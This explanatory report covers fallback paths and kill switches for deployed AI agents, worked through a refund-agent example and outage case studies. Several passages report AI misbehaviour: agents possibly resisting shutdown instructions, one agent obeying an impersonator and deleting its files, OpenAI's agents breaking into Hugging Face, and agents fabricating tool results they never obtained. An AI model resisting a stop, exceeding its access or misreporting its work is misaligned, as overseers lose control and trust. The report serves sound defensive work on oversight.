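# Testing fallback and kill-switch paths in deployed AI systems, and what counts as readiness

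## What are fallback paths and kill switches in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system consists of a model and the software around it. In most current products, the model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The software is an ordinary program that passes the user's message to the model, reads the model's output, and holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for databases, mail servers and payment services.

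Operators usually give a deployed AI system two standby mechanisms, a fallback path and a kill switch. The *fallback path* keeps the service running, in reduced or manual form, when someone withdraws the AI component or it fails, for example by returning nothing usable. The *kill switch* is any mechanism that lets an authorised person or an automatic rule stop the system or cut off its ability to act. It is used when the system does harm, which can happen while all server health checks are normal.

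A kill switch depends on a fallback path, because turning the model off leaves users with whatever the fallback provides. If the only fallback is an error page, using the switch replaces one outage with another. *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, therefore lists "off-with-fallback" first among the things a switch must do.

### The refund agent

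Suppose an online shop has a support agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The agent's program calls model A, which an outside company hosts. If A fails, the program switches to model B, from a different company, and if B also fails, it falls back to a web form that feeds a queue for human staff. In an emergency, the shop can set a stop flag, which the program checks before every action, and can also revoke the credentials the agent uses to pay out money.

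When model A breaks down, the fallback path runs like this:

1. The program sends a customer's message to model A and gets an error, or nothing within ten seconds.
2. It tries once more, then sends the conversation to model B.
3. If B fails too, the customer sees a form asking for the order number and the complaint.
4. A member of staff takes the entry from the queue, answers it, and pays any refund from a staff account.
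5. Once A works again, the program sends new conversations back to it. Engineers call this return to normal operation *failback*.

The stop path begins with a different sort of trouble. Model A answers promptly, and the agent pays refunds that the shop's policy forbids.

1. The duty manager learns of the refunds and decides to stop the agent.
2. She sets the stop flag. The program reads it before its next action and takes none.
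3. She revokes the payment credentials at the payment provider, so that a copy of the program that missed the flag can request money and get none.
4. She cancels the refunds still waiting in the payment queue.
5. The program shows every customer the form, and staff work through the queue by hand.

Suppose she decides to stop the system at 14:00 and sets the flag at 14:02, but forgets the queue, and a last batch of refunds goes out at 14:11. The *time to stop* is eleven minutes, measured from the decision to the system's last outside effect. The refunds in that batch are *residual actions*, meaning actions that still take effect after the stop order, such as queued payments or tasks the agent has delegated.

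*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, treats this as the normal case. Work an agent has started continues after the agent is halted, so a shutdown also has to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The shutdown may also start new work if another task is set to run when the agent's regular signal stops. Similarly, if the shop's manager had only blocked access to model A, the program would have registered a failure and passed the conversation to model B, along with the payment tool, and the refunds could have continued. Her stop has to skip model B and send the conversation to the form.

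### What a service can fall back to

A second model preserves most of the service if it gets the context. *ContinuityBench* (2026) studied the handover from a small OpenAI model to an Anthropic model that had only the forwarded conversation history. If the shop's program forwards just the latest message, model B will ask the customer for the order number again. The second model can also be deliberately weaker. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, describes Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers diverted requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model.

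Another option is to return to an earlier version of the same system. This is the usual remedy for bad software, but it works less well for AI systems. According to tianpan.co, a provider may change the model without changing its name, in which case the older code runs on the changed model and produces the same faults. An earlier version is a dependable fallback only if the operator can also pin the model version.

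A fallback can use fixed rules instead of a model. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a language model writes the hints. When the model fails entirely, the game shows generic templates, so it stays playable even if the model never produces a successful response. Similarly, a shop could show its refund policy as a static page. Staff answering a queue can handle far more varied requests, but only as fast as they can work.

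The last-resort fallback is to refuse the request. For an agent that moves money, a plain "not available" may be the right response, since a wrong payment costs more than a late one. The message should still include where people can go instead.

Operators often chain several fallbacks together, which then have to share a limited amount of time. The system in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) tries another language model for at most 35 seconds, then an outside translation service for at most 20, and reserves 10 seconds for an emergency translator. Without that reserve, the earlier fallbacks could use up all the time the user is willing to wait. The system also labels machine translation as such, so that readers do not mistake it for the output they asked for.

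### How much a stop can stop

Stops come in sizes. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. Its sales argument is that on most platforms the only available lever takes every healthy agent down along with the faulty one. A vendor would say so, but tianpan.co reaches the same view from the engineer's side and wants a separate switch for each customer and each operation. In the refund shop, the levels look like this:

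| Level of stop | What it does in the shop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Blocks a single refund | The agent's next action |
| One session | Freezes one conversation | All other conversations |
| One agent | Sets the support agent's stop flag | Refunds already queued; the shop's other agents |
| One tool or credential | Revokes the payment credentials | The chat, including promises of refunds the agent can no longer pay |
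| A whole fleet | Cuts all the shop's agents off from models and tools | Human staff; model A's service to other companies |
| All inference of a model | Model A's provider stops running it for anyone | The shop's program, tool calls already issued, and model B |

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce output. The provider controls a stop at that level, and the shop experiences it as an outage.

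Revoking a credential can take more steps than the table suggests. In Okta's identity management product, an administrator has to disable three separate components to stop an agent from obtaining new access tokens. Tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. An agent may also have passed access on to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.

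### Manual and automatic triggers

Okta's switch is purely manual. A rule can also trigger a switch automatically when a measurement, such as hourly spending or the share of requests the model refuses, crosses a threshold. Automation is faster, since tianpan.co estimates that even a very good team rarely takes less than five minutes to go from detecting a problem to paging someone and flipping the flag. But with an automatic switch, a false alarm can shut down a healthy service. MuleSoft's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, combines automatic detection with a human decision, so that nothing goes into quarantine without review.

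A kill switch advertised as automatic may not shut anything off by default. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature for stopping agents that run repeatedly on the same records. A job checks the logs once a day and can disable the trigger after three consecutive days of excessive runs, but by default it only sends warning emails. The feature is meant to prevent wasted spending, so a three-day delay may be tolerable there, but it would not be for the refund agent.

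OpenAI now makes stopping the default. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company overhauled its response system after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. When a monitor raises an alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

### Asking the model, or cutting it off

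A stop can be an instruction to halt, which works only if the agent complies. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures compliance by inserting a shutdown request into an agent's task and recording what the agent does next. Perez reviews such experiments and concludes that instructions and training alone cannot reliably enforce a stop.

The alternative is to put the switch outside the model, because a separate program carries out the model's requests. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and the program with the mail account sends it. If an operator revokes that account's credentials or cuts its connection, the email stays unsent whatever the model writes. TechTarget accordingly advises keeping the switch entirely outside the model's reasoning loop. Its claim that an agent with the option to ignore a kill command will do so is too strong, since, as Perez notes, the experiments show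 that resistance is possible, not that it is common. That possibility is enough to justify an outside stop, because an emergency mechanism that only usually works is a poor one.

An agent can also be too willing to obey a stop order. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Something other than the agent should authenticate stop orders.

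An external control works only where the operator has installed it. In its announcement, MuleSoft promises to block an agent across all its model gateways at once, but in its documentation it instructs administrators to apply the blocking policy to each gateway separately. An agent can still get through any gateway they leave out.

### Why there is no single plug

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt an agent running on a large hosted model: the model itself, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control these places, and halting the agent at any one of them leaves some activity or effects in place. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can be started elsewhere. If someone stops the model from answering, the program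 still has tool calls under way. Even a power cut doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already placed, and it may destroy the logs that would show what happened.

A provider runs copies of a model on many machines, so switching off one leaves the others to do its work. The provider can still stop every copy by refusing all requests, which is how Anthropic could withdraw two models from all users in June 2026, but a customer cannot. Nobody can shut down all AI at once, an idea that a security executive quoted by IT Brew compared to shutting down the internet globally.

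Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. Even the developer cannot shut down these copies, because they don't depend on its servers or accounts. California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 reflected this limit. According to Perez, its "full shutdown" covered only the model derivatives that the developer controlled.

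A kill switch that could reach private copies of a model would have to be built into the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for processors that stop running by default unless someone renews their licence. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank thinks they need hardening against determined evasion, and they would not affect chips built without them. Any organisation can apply the same principle by using credentials that expire after a set time.

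### Faults that do not show

When model A fails, customers complain and the shop knows within minutes. But if model B's access key has expired, nobody notices because nobody is calling model B. Maintenance engineers call this second kind of fault a *hidden failure*. Reliability Academy's *Hidden Failures in Maintenance* (2022) defines it as a failure that is not evident under normal operating circumstances, and notes that such failures typically occur in standby and protective functions. In a standby path, the fault goes unnoticed until a test or an emergency.

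Fallback paths and kill switches have close counterparts in older machinery. A fallback path is like the standby pump in Reliability Academy's example, which runs only when the duty pump is down and can stay broken for a long time while the water flows as usual. A kill switch is like the safety valve in Reliabilityweb's example, which should open above 200 psi on a boiler that normally runs below 180. If the valve is stuck, the boiler behaves exactly as it would with a working valve as long as the pressure stays normal. In both cases, it takes two faults to cause damage, which is why Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003) holds that an analysis of single failures is not acceptable when one of them is hidden.

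A *real demand*, an actual failure or emergency in which someone needs the standby path, will expose such a fault at the worst moment. The other way to find it is a *synthetic test*, a staged failure or stop order that makes the path run when there is no emergency. The idea is much older than AI. According to NEI Magazine, the American nuclear industry runs its standby equipment for this purpose and calls these runs surveillance tests. A synthetic test becomes a *drill* when it includes the people who would have to decide and act. In a drill at the shop, the duty manager has to find the stop flag herself, and the staff have to empty the queue.

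A test's *cadence* is the fixed schedule on which an operator repeats it. *Test coverage* is the share of possible hidden failures that the test would reveal. It is easy to overestimate. For example, sending one message to model B would expose the expired key but would not show whether B can handle a Saturday's traffic. *Readiness* means current evidence that a path will do its job within a stated time, with the staff and capacity available. A line in the shop's manual naming model B as the backup is not such evidence, but a log of B serving all customers for an hour last Saturday comes much closer.

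## Why do standby paths stop working when nobody uses them?

A fallback written for last year's launch has the same code today, but the provider's interface, the access keys, the traffic and the people on shift have changed. Such changes sometimes break the main path too, but someone fixes those faults the same day, whereas faults on an unused standby path go unnoticed and accumulate.

Pan's *Fallback Path Atrophy*, another post on tianpan.co, describes a typical case. A team writes a fallback for model timeouts and runs it once, at launch. In week six a colleague reorganises the data that the program attaches to each request, and in week nine a library update moves a setting. Neither change touches the fallback's own code, so no reviewer opens it, and at the next outage it crashes in front of a customer. Pan argues that most fallback bugs come from work on the main path. He gives no figures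 for this, but Knight Capital's loss in 2012 followed the pattern closely.

Automated tests can miss a broken fallback. Engineers often test a fallback by replaying a recorded error message from the provider and checking that the program reacts. If the provider later changes the message, the recording stays the same, so the test still passes even though the fallback no longer works.

Pan thinks AI products suffer more from this decay than other software, because their prompts, model versions and interfaces change so quickly. He also expects them to need their fallbacks more often. He estimates that language model services are available 99.0–99.5% of the time, against 99.97% for the control systems of a healthy cloud provider, or roughly four to seven hours of failure a month against thirteen minutes. These are one practitioner's rough figures. If they are right, a fallback would run every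 month and have less time to decay, but these failures would not exercise a kill switch.

### Keys, interfaces and prompts

Many access keys expire, or an administrator replaces them on a schedule. When the refund shop replaces its keys, the engineer fixes whatever visibly stops working, so they overlook model B's key.

Short-lived keys help an operator stop an agent, so the operator can't just make every key permanent. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how Amazon keeps keys fresh by continually pushing new credentials to its customers' servers before they are needed. Each credential remains valid for many hours, so a break in the supply does no immediate harm. That long validity would be a drawback for the refund agent's payment credentials, because a copy of the program cut off from the supply could keep making payments for hours unless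 someone also revoked the credentials it held.

A standby path can stop working when either model's provider changes its interface. Model B's provider may rename a field or retire the version that the shop's program requests, and then the call to B fails. Model A's provider may change how it signals overload. If the program switches to B only when it receives a particular overload error, it will not recognise the new signal and will never try B, even if B is working.

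Problems with a prompt, the instructions that the program sends with each request, are harder to notice. The shop's team edits the prompt for months to correct model A's mistakes. When the shop switches to model B, B receives either the launch version, which lacks the current refund policy, or the current version, which is worded to offset model A's habits. For example, the team may have told model A to be less strict about missing receipts. Model B was never strict, so with the same instruction it accepts claims with no evidence. An expired key produces an error, but model B answers promptly and fluently, so the shop may not notice the problem until it counts the refunds.

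### Flags, capacity and staff

A stop flag is one of many settings that let engineers turn code on or off without releasing a new version. These flags accumulate, so teams delete old ones. Unleash, which sells flag-management software, advises giving most flags an owner and an expiry date, but accepts kill switches on core components as long-lived flags. Without that exception, a stop flag that nobody has touched for a year looks like any other leftover flag. If an engineer deletes the code that checks the flag but leaves the control on the duty manager's screen, the manager can set the flag and the agent will keep running.

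A fixed standby capacity becomes too small as the business grows. The shop may have arranged for model B to take 100 requests a minute when that was its whole traffic, but now need 1,000. Even if the agreed limit is high enough, model B's provider may be unable to meet it during a large outage, because model A's other customers will turn to that provider at the same time.

A stop path can also depend on the system it has to stop. If the shop keeps its stop flag in the same database that the agent uses, a runaway agent can flood the database with requests and prevent the program from reading the flag. What the program does then depends on a choice somebody made earlier, perhaps without thinking about emergencies. Unleash recommends that applications keep a local copy of their flags and continue working if the flag service is unreachable. This prevents the flag service from taking the whole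 application down, but if the saved copy is set to "run", the application will miss a new stop order. An agent that moves money should probably halt once its copy is more than a minute or so old, even if this causes some needless stops.

Staff lose manual skills they don't use, just as unused code decays. Before the agent arrived, the shop's support team issued refunds all day. A year later, some of them have left, their replacements have only handled the odd cases the agent passes on, and an administrator may have removed the team's payment rights because nobody seemed to use them. The refund queue still exists, but the team takes far longer to clear it than it did in the old records.

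### A power cut in London

In an accident at a London data centre in October 2026, several of these faults occurred together in physical equipment. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the site had two main electricity feeds, a bank of diesel generators and batteries that could power it for about five minutes. A quarterly generator test had revealed problems, so technicians disconnected feed B for repairs. Less than a week after the test, a cable fault cut feed A.

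The generators should have started automatically, but the controller's sensors were on the supply side of the open breaker, where they still detected voltage on the disconnected feed B. The controller therefore treated the site as powered and sent no start signal. Its backup ran identical logic and also sent no start signal. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller blocked them for the same reason. The batteries ran out, and the team restored power from a third, standby supply about an hour after the cable fault.

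Some customers had arranged to move their work to neighbouring data centres, but some of those moves failed too, partly because there was not enough capacity. Google has since corrected the controller and written manual steps that can be completed before the batteries run out. The on-site team now practises them twice per shift. Such frequent practice may be partly a reaction to the accident, but Google evidently does not think a written procedure alone will keep staff able to carry out the steps.

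The quarterly test found a real fault, but it did not show how the generators would behave during the repair. An operator who tests only the normal arrangement learns little about how the standby path will behave during maintenance, when less spare equipment is available.

### Knight Capital: a return to worse code

Knight Capital, an American broker, used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight consented to without admitting or denying the findings.

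In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when to stop, but this did no harm for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, and the server kept sending orders that customers had not asked for.

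Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, a natural response to trouble after a software release. This made matters worse because customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, and the flag triggered Power Peg in the older code on those servers.

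A rollback brings back the old code but leaves the new inputs in place. An AI operator takes a similar risk by restoring last month's prompt while the agent keeps this month's tools. Knight's staff were improvising under pressure, but the SEC's account suggests that even a small rehearsal with current orders would have revealed the mismatch.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the trading continued. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

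One trading group at Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing comparable. The firm's main risk monitor needed a person to watch it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading volume was high. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

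In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data, and it lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk mistakenly kept using that data after trading resumed on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and the router sent such orders ten months later.

### Facebook: recovery tools on the failed network

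On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a routine command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres, and the command disconnected the whole backbone. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. The bug was a hidden failure in a protective function. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook declined to add anything, so outsiders cannot tell how long the bug had existed or whether a test would have found it.

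A second protective rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers that translate its web names into network addresses. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centres, its servers stop advertising themselves to the internet, so that traffic goes to a healthy site instead. This works when one site is in trouble, but with the backbone down, every site withdrew at once. No healthy site was left to take the traffic, and nobody outside could find the servers even though they still worked.

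Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed the address service, which was also unavailable. Facebook therefore sent people to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify, even from inside. Richard (2022) told a conference of engineers in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

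Facebook took drills unusually seriously. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) describes how the company switched off a whole data centre for a day, removing tens of megawatts of load. When the network returned after Facebook's 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff knew from the drills how to bring the load back gradually, and they did so without another major failure.

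But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone. Drills that remove one data centre leave the network and its tools available for repairs, so they could not reveal that the repairs depended on the network. The refund shop would make a similar mistake if it practised stopping the agent only while the company's login system was working, because a real emergency might take that system down too.

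### Google Cloud: an off switch that worked, slowly

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how much can go wrong even when engineers have prepared an off switch and it works. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an affected customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) preserves the updates Google published that day.

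On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether requests to its cloud are authorised and within their limits. Google installed the new code region by region, a precaution that normally catches faults early. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. Two weeks later, a change of that kind arrived with blank fields the code could not handle. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

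The new feature had what Google calls a "red button" for turning it off. The day went roughly as follows:

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:45 | The faulty policy change enters the system |
| By 10:47 | Engineers start investigating |
| By 10:55 | They have found the cause and are preparing the red button |
| About 11:10 | The red button is ready to roll out |
| By 11:25 | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions begin to recover |
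| 12:48 | Every region except us-central1, in Iowa, is over the main problem |
| 13:49 | The main outage ends |
| 18:18 | The last affected service, which runs AI models for customers, recovers |

Google finished rolling out the switch about half an hour after the cause was known. It does not explain why the switch, which it had prepared in advance, took a quarter of an hour to be ready for rollout. A timed test would have measured this delay, which a test that only confirmed that the switch existed would have missed.

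The longer delay in Iowa came from the restart. As the many copies of Service Control restarted, they all queried the same database and overloaded it. Engineers usually prevent this by making each program wait a random interval before trying again, but Service Control lacked that feature. Staff had to slow the restarts and direct some of the traffic elsewhere. The off switch had already removed the original fault by then. The remaining problem was one of failback, and it appears only when a large system restarts under real load.

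Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it along with the services it covered.

After its cloud outage, Google promised to make Service Control *fail open*, meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. That is reasonable for a check on usage limits, but it would be dangerous for the refund agent's stop flag, because a broken check would let the agent keep paying refunds. Before operators apply this lesson to a stop path, they need to decide whether wrongly blocking an action or wrongly allowing it would be worse.

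### Amazon's case against fallback

If rarely used paths decay, it may be better not to have them. The AWS article argues this and reports that Amazon almost never uses fallback. Jacob Gabrielson, who wrote it, traces the idea to a 2006 internal paper in a blog post of the same name, *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (A Nickel's Worth, 2019). He uses "fallback" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a different mechanism that achieves the same result. He calls switching to another copy of the same thing "failover" and does not object to it.

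Gabrielson objects that fallbacks are hard to test realistically, because a staged error lacks the overload and confusion of a real one. The fallback can also fail. It must be worse than the main path in some respect, or the operator would use it all the time, so switching to it adds a handicap when the system is already in trouble. Gabrielson also warns that any bug in the fallback may stay hidden for years, until the engineers who wrote the code have forgotten how it works.

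His main example dates from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds, which came from a supply chain database. Because the database could not handle the traffic, each web server cached recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would fall back to querying the database directly. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

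Gabrielson prefers to strengthen the main path, let the calling program retry, or deliver data before anyone needs it. If a service needs two mechanisms, it should run both all the time and treat both results as equally valid. For example, it can get an answer from each and choose between them at random. Constant use keeps either path from decaying unnoticed.

The argument is strongest against fallbacks that shift a heavy load onto something other people need, as in the 2001 outage. It is much weaker against the shop's static page with its refund policy, which puts almost no load on anything and contains little that could break. Gabrielson's evidence also comes from Amazon's own experience, and Amazon owns most of the systems it wants to strengthen, whereas the refund shop rents model A and cannot make it more reliable.

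### Two models in constant use

The shop can largely follow Gabrielson's advice for a second model by sending, say, 80% of conversations to model A and 20% to model B every day. An expired key or a renamed field then causes visible errors within minutes, and staff who review B's answers will notice if the prompt no longer suits B. The engineers also stay familiar with both models.

This takes more work than keeping an idle backup, because the shop has to maintain and evaluate two sets of prompts. If B is weaker, a fifth of the customers also get poorer service on an ordinary day. Gabrielson's random choice between two answers is fine for looking up a shipping speed, but when an agent has payment tools, the shop should send each conversation to only one model. If both models acted on it, the customer might receive two refunds.

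Constant use doesn't guarantee enough capacity either. If B normally handles 20% of conversations, it must take five times its usual load when A fails. With an even split, B's load would only double, but its provider would still have to handle other customers switching from A. The two models may also share a component. In February 2026, a faulty change to one safety filter disrupted all of Google's Gemini models on its cloud for almost two hours, so alternating between two Gemini versions would not have helped a shop.

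The shop can exercise the manual queue in a similar way by giving staff a small share of ordinary refund requests every day, which keeps up their skills and keeps their payment permissions working. But it can't keep enough people on shift to handle the agent's entire workload just in case, so it still has to find out how quickly it could bring in more.

### A kill switch cannot run all the time

A kill switch cannot be treated this way, because the shop cannot run its agent and stop it at the same time. Parts of the switch do run constantly, since the program checks the stop flag before every action, but on an ordinary day the flag is always set to "run". Expiring credentials have the same limitation, because the program renews them many times a day but nobody sees what it does when a renewal is refused. Gabrielson allows for such cases and says that if a fallback is essential, Amazon exercises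 it as often as possible in production. For a kill switch, that means making small, real stops where they are harmless and staging the rest.

Using a kill switch successfully in some cases doesn't show that it will work in others. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has a kill switch for disabling individual faulty traffic rules. Engineers had used it successfully several times and had a written procedure for it. On 5 December 2025 they followed that procedure, but applied the switch to a type of rule on which nobody had used it before. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later step in the program tried to read the skipped rule's result, which didn't exist, and failed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that a system meant to improve reliability had caused the damage. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and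 affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to Converge Digest.

The bug had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare's engineers had followed a procedure to use the switch successfully before, but only on other types of rule. Cloudflare reports in *Code Orange fail small complete* that it has since finished work that would have prevented the outage, including measures against gradual drift.

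## How is a fallback path tested with staged failures?

Engineers test a fallback path by making the main path fail on purpose, a method called *fault injection*. In the refund shop, an injector sits between the agent's program and model A. On command, it withholds A's reply or returns an error instead, so the program behaves as if A had failed. Model A keeps working, and the engineers can end the test at any time by switching the injector off.

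### From staged failure to failback

The engineers first choose one failure and the requests it will affect. They should select whole conversations, not single calls to the model. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that when faults occur at random at each step, longer tasks are more likely to encounter one. For example, if each request takes four calls, an injector that breaks 1% of calls disrupts about 4% of requests (1 − 0.99⁴).

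Next, the team writes down what should happen. In AWS's advice on building agents, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends three acceptance criteria for each scenario: which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable, and how long recovery should take. The team has to write these before the test, because people who have just watched model B give mediocre answers can easily persuade themselves that they expected them.

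Then they inject the failure and confirm that it happened. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to different model providers, used to let users simulate a failure by adding a flag to a request. According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the gateway has ignored these flags since version 1.85.0. An old test script that still sends one gets a normal answer from the main model. If the script only checks that an answer arrived, it passes without the fallback running. According to LiteLLM's *Reliable completions*, a header on each successful response gives the number of fallbacks attempted, which a test can check.

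During the switch-over, the engineers measure how long customers wait. Many programs contain a *circuit breaker*, which trips after repeated errors, stops calls to the failing service and sends everything to the fallback for a while. tianpan.co's *Your Fallback Path Is the Only Untested Code in Production* (2026) says the breaker should trip on the right signal within seconds. If the shop's breaker never trips, every customer waits ten seconds for model A, then ten more for the retry, before model B receives the message.

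A fallback test has to check the content of the response as well as whether one came back. In *ContinuityBench*, which comes from a company that sells gateways, testers plant a fact in the first message of a conversation, such as a favourite cuisine, and stage the failure just as the user asks about it. When the gateway forwarded only the latest message, the fallback model recalled the fact in none of 750 cases. When it forwarded the whole history, the model recalled the fact in 744. *ContinuityBench* notes that ordinary health checks pass in both situations.

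Agents also vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who compared one faulty run with one clean run would blame the fault for many ordinary differences. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, therefore advise stating acceptance criteria as results over many runs. For the same reason, a test needs a control group of requests without the fault.

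Finally, the engineers end the staged failure and watch the failback. New conversations should return to model A, while those that began on B either stay there or take their history with them. If A was only slow, its reply may arrive after B has already issued the refund, and a program that acts on both replies will pay twice. The team should also test an intermittent fault, because a program that handles a single outage may still switch back and forth when A is unstable. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) includes intermittent faults alongside permanent and temporary ones.

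### Which failures to stage

Each kind of failure exercises a different part of the path. In the refund shop, the main ones look like this:

| Failure | What the injector does | A hidden failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Withholds model A's reply | Customers sit through every retry before B gets the message |
| Server error | Returns an error at once | The program does not recognise the error and never switches |
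| Rate limit | Returns "too many requests" | The program retries immediately and adds to the overload |
| Malformed output | Cuts the reply off halfway | The program crashes while reading it |
| Empty retrieval | Returns nothing when the agent looks up the refund policy | The agent invents a policy |
| Withdrawn model | Reports that the model no longer exists | The program keeps retrying a model that will never return |
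| Wrong answer on time | Replaces the reply with a plausible but false one | Nothing notices, so the fallback never starts |

A slow service can cause problems that a failed one doesn't. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein et al., 2019) describes a Netflix experiment that added about 900 milliseconds of delay to one service. The calling program's timeout was far too long, so waiting requests tied up all its workers, and for a time it served the fallback unconditionally. A test that returned immediate errors would have missed this problem because it would have freed the workers.

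The program also has to stop retrying when a retry can't succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies faults on this basis. A retry can succeed after a brief timeout, but not after the provider has suspended the account. Pan considers rate limits the most common reason for AI fallbacks to run, and suggests simulating them by temporarily cutting the configured limit by 90%. The shop should do this to model B as well as model A, and should sometimes break both at the same time, because a test reaches the web form only when both models fail.

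A tool failure can go unnoticed when the agent makes up a result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) injected nine types of fault into agents' tools. In 6–26% of the faulted runs, the agent confidently reported a result it had never obtained. The type of fault affected the outcome more than the choice of model did, so a team that has tested only timeouts knows little about how its agent handles a search that returns no results.

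Sometimes every component responds and the work still fails. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* gives examples such as a changed input format, a delayed approval and a rejection by a later system. Suppose the shop's payment provider starts requiring a reason code and rejects refunds without one. The test should check that the agent doesn't tell customers their money is on its way.

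### The answer that is on time but wrong

A timeout or an error triggers the fallback by itself. In *silent degradation*, model A's answers get worse but still arrive promptly, so the fallback starts only if something detects the decline. A staged wrong answer therefore tests both the detector and the fallback path. If model B never takes over, either could have failed.

The shop can test the switch to B and the detector separately. The engineers first trigger the detector's alarm by hand and check that conversations move to B. Then they inject wrong answers and count how many the detector catches and how many correct answers it flags.

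Kraishan's experiment shows how difficult the second part is. It covered six models and 24 multi-step tasks, and most trials contained one faulty tool call. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20–60%, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool worked correctly. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. Kraishan used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind today's best, so current agents may do better.

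A detector with those rates would be nearly useless for judging single answers. Suppose 2% of model A's answers are wrong. Among 10,000 answers, the detector would flag about 118 of the 200 wrong ones and about 2,600 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only about 4% of the answers it flagged would be wrong. The shop could instead switch models when the overall share of flagged answers rises. If half of A's answers went wrong, that share would jump from 27% to 43%, which would be obvious within minutes. If 5% went wrong, it would rise by only one percentage point, and the shop would need about 8,000 answers to distinguish the change from chance.

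A better detector compares the answer with something the model did not write. For instance, it can check the order database to confirm that a refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a detector that uses rules like this and declines to answer when a check fails. With faults in a quarter of cases, it answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% without protection. This kind of detector can't catch a fault that passes all its checks, such as a refund of the right amount to a customer who isn't entitled to one.

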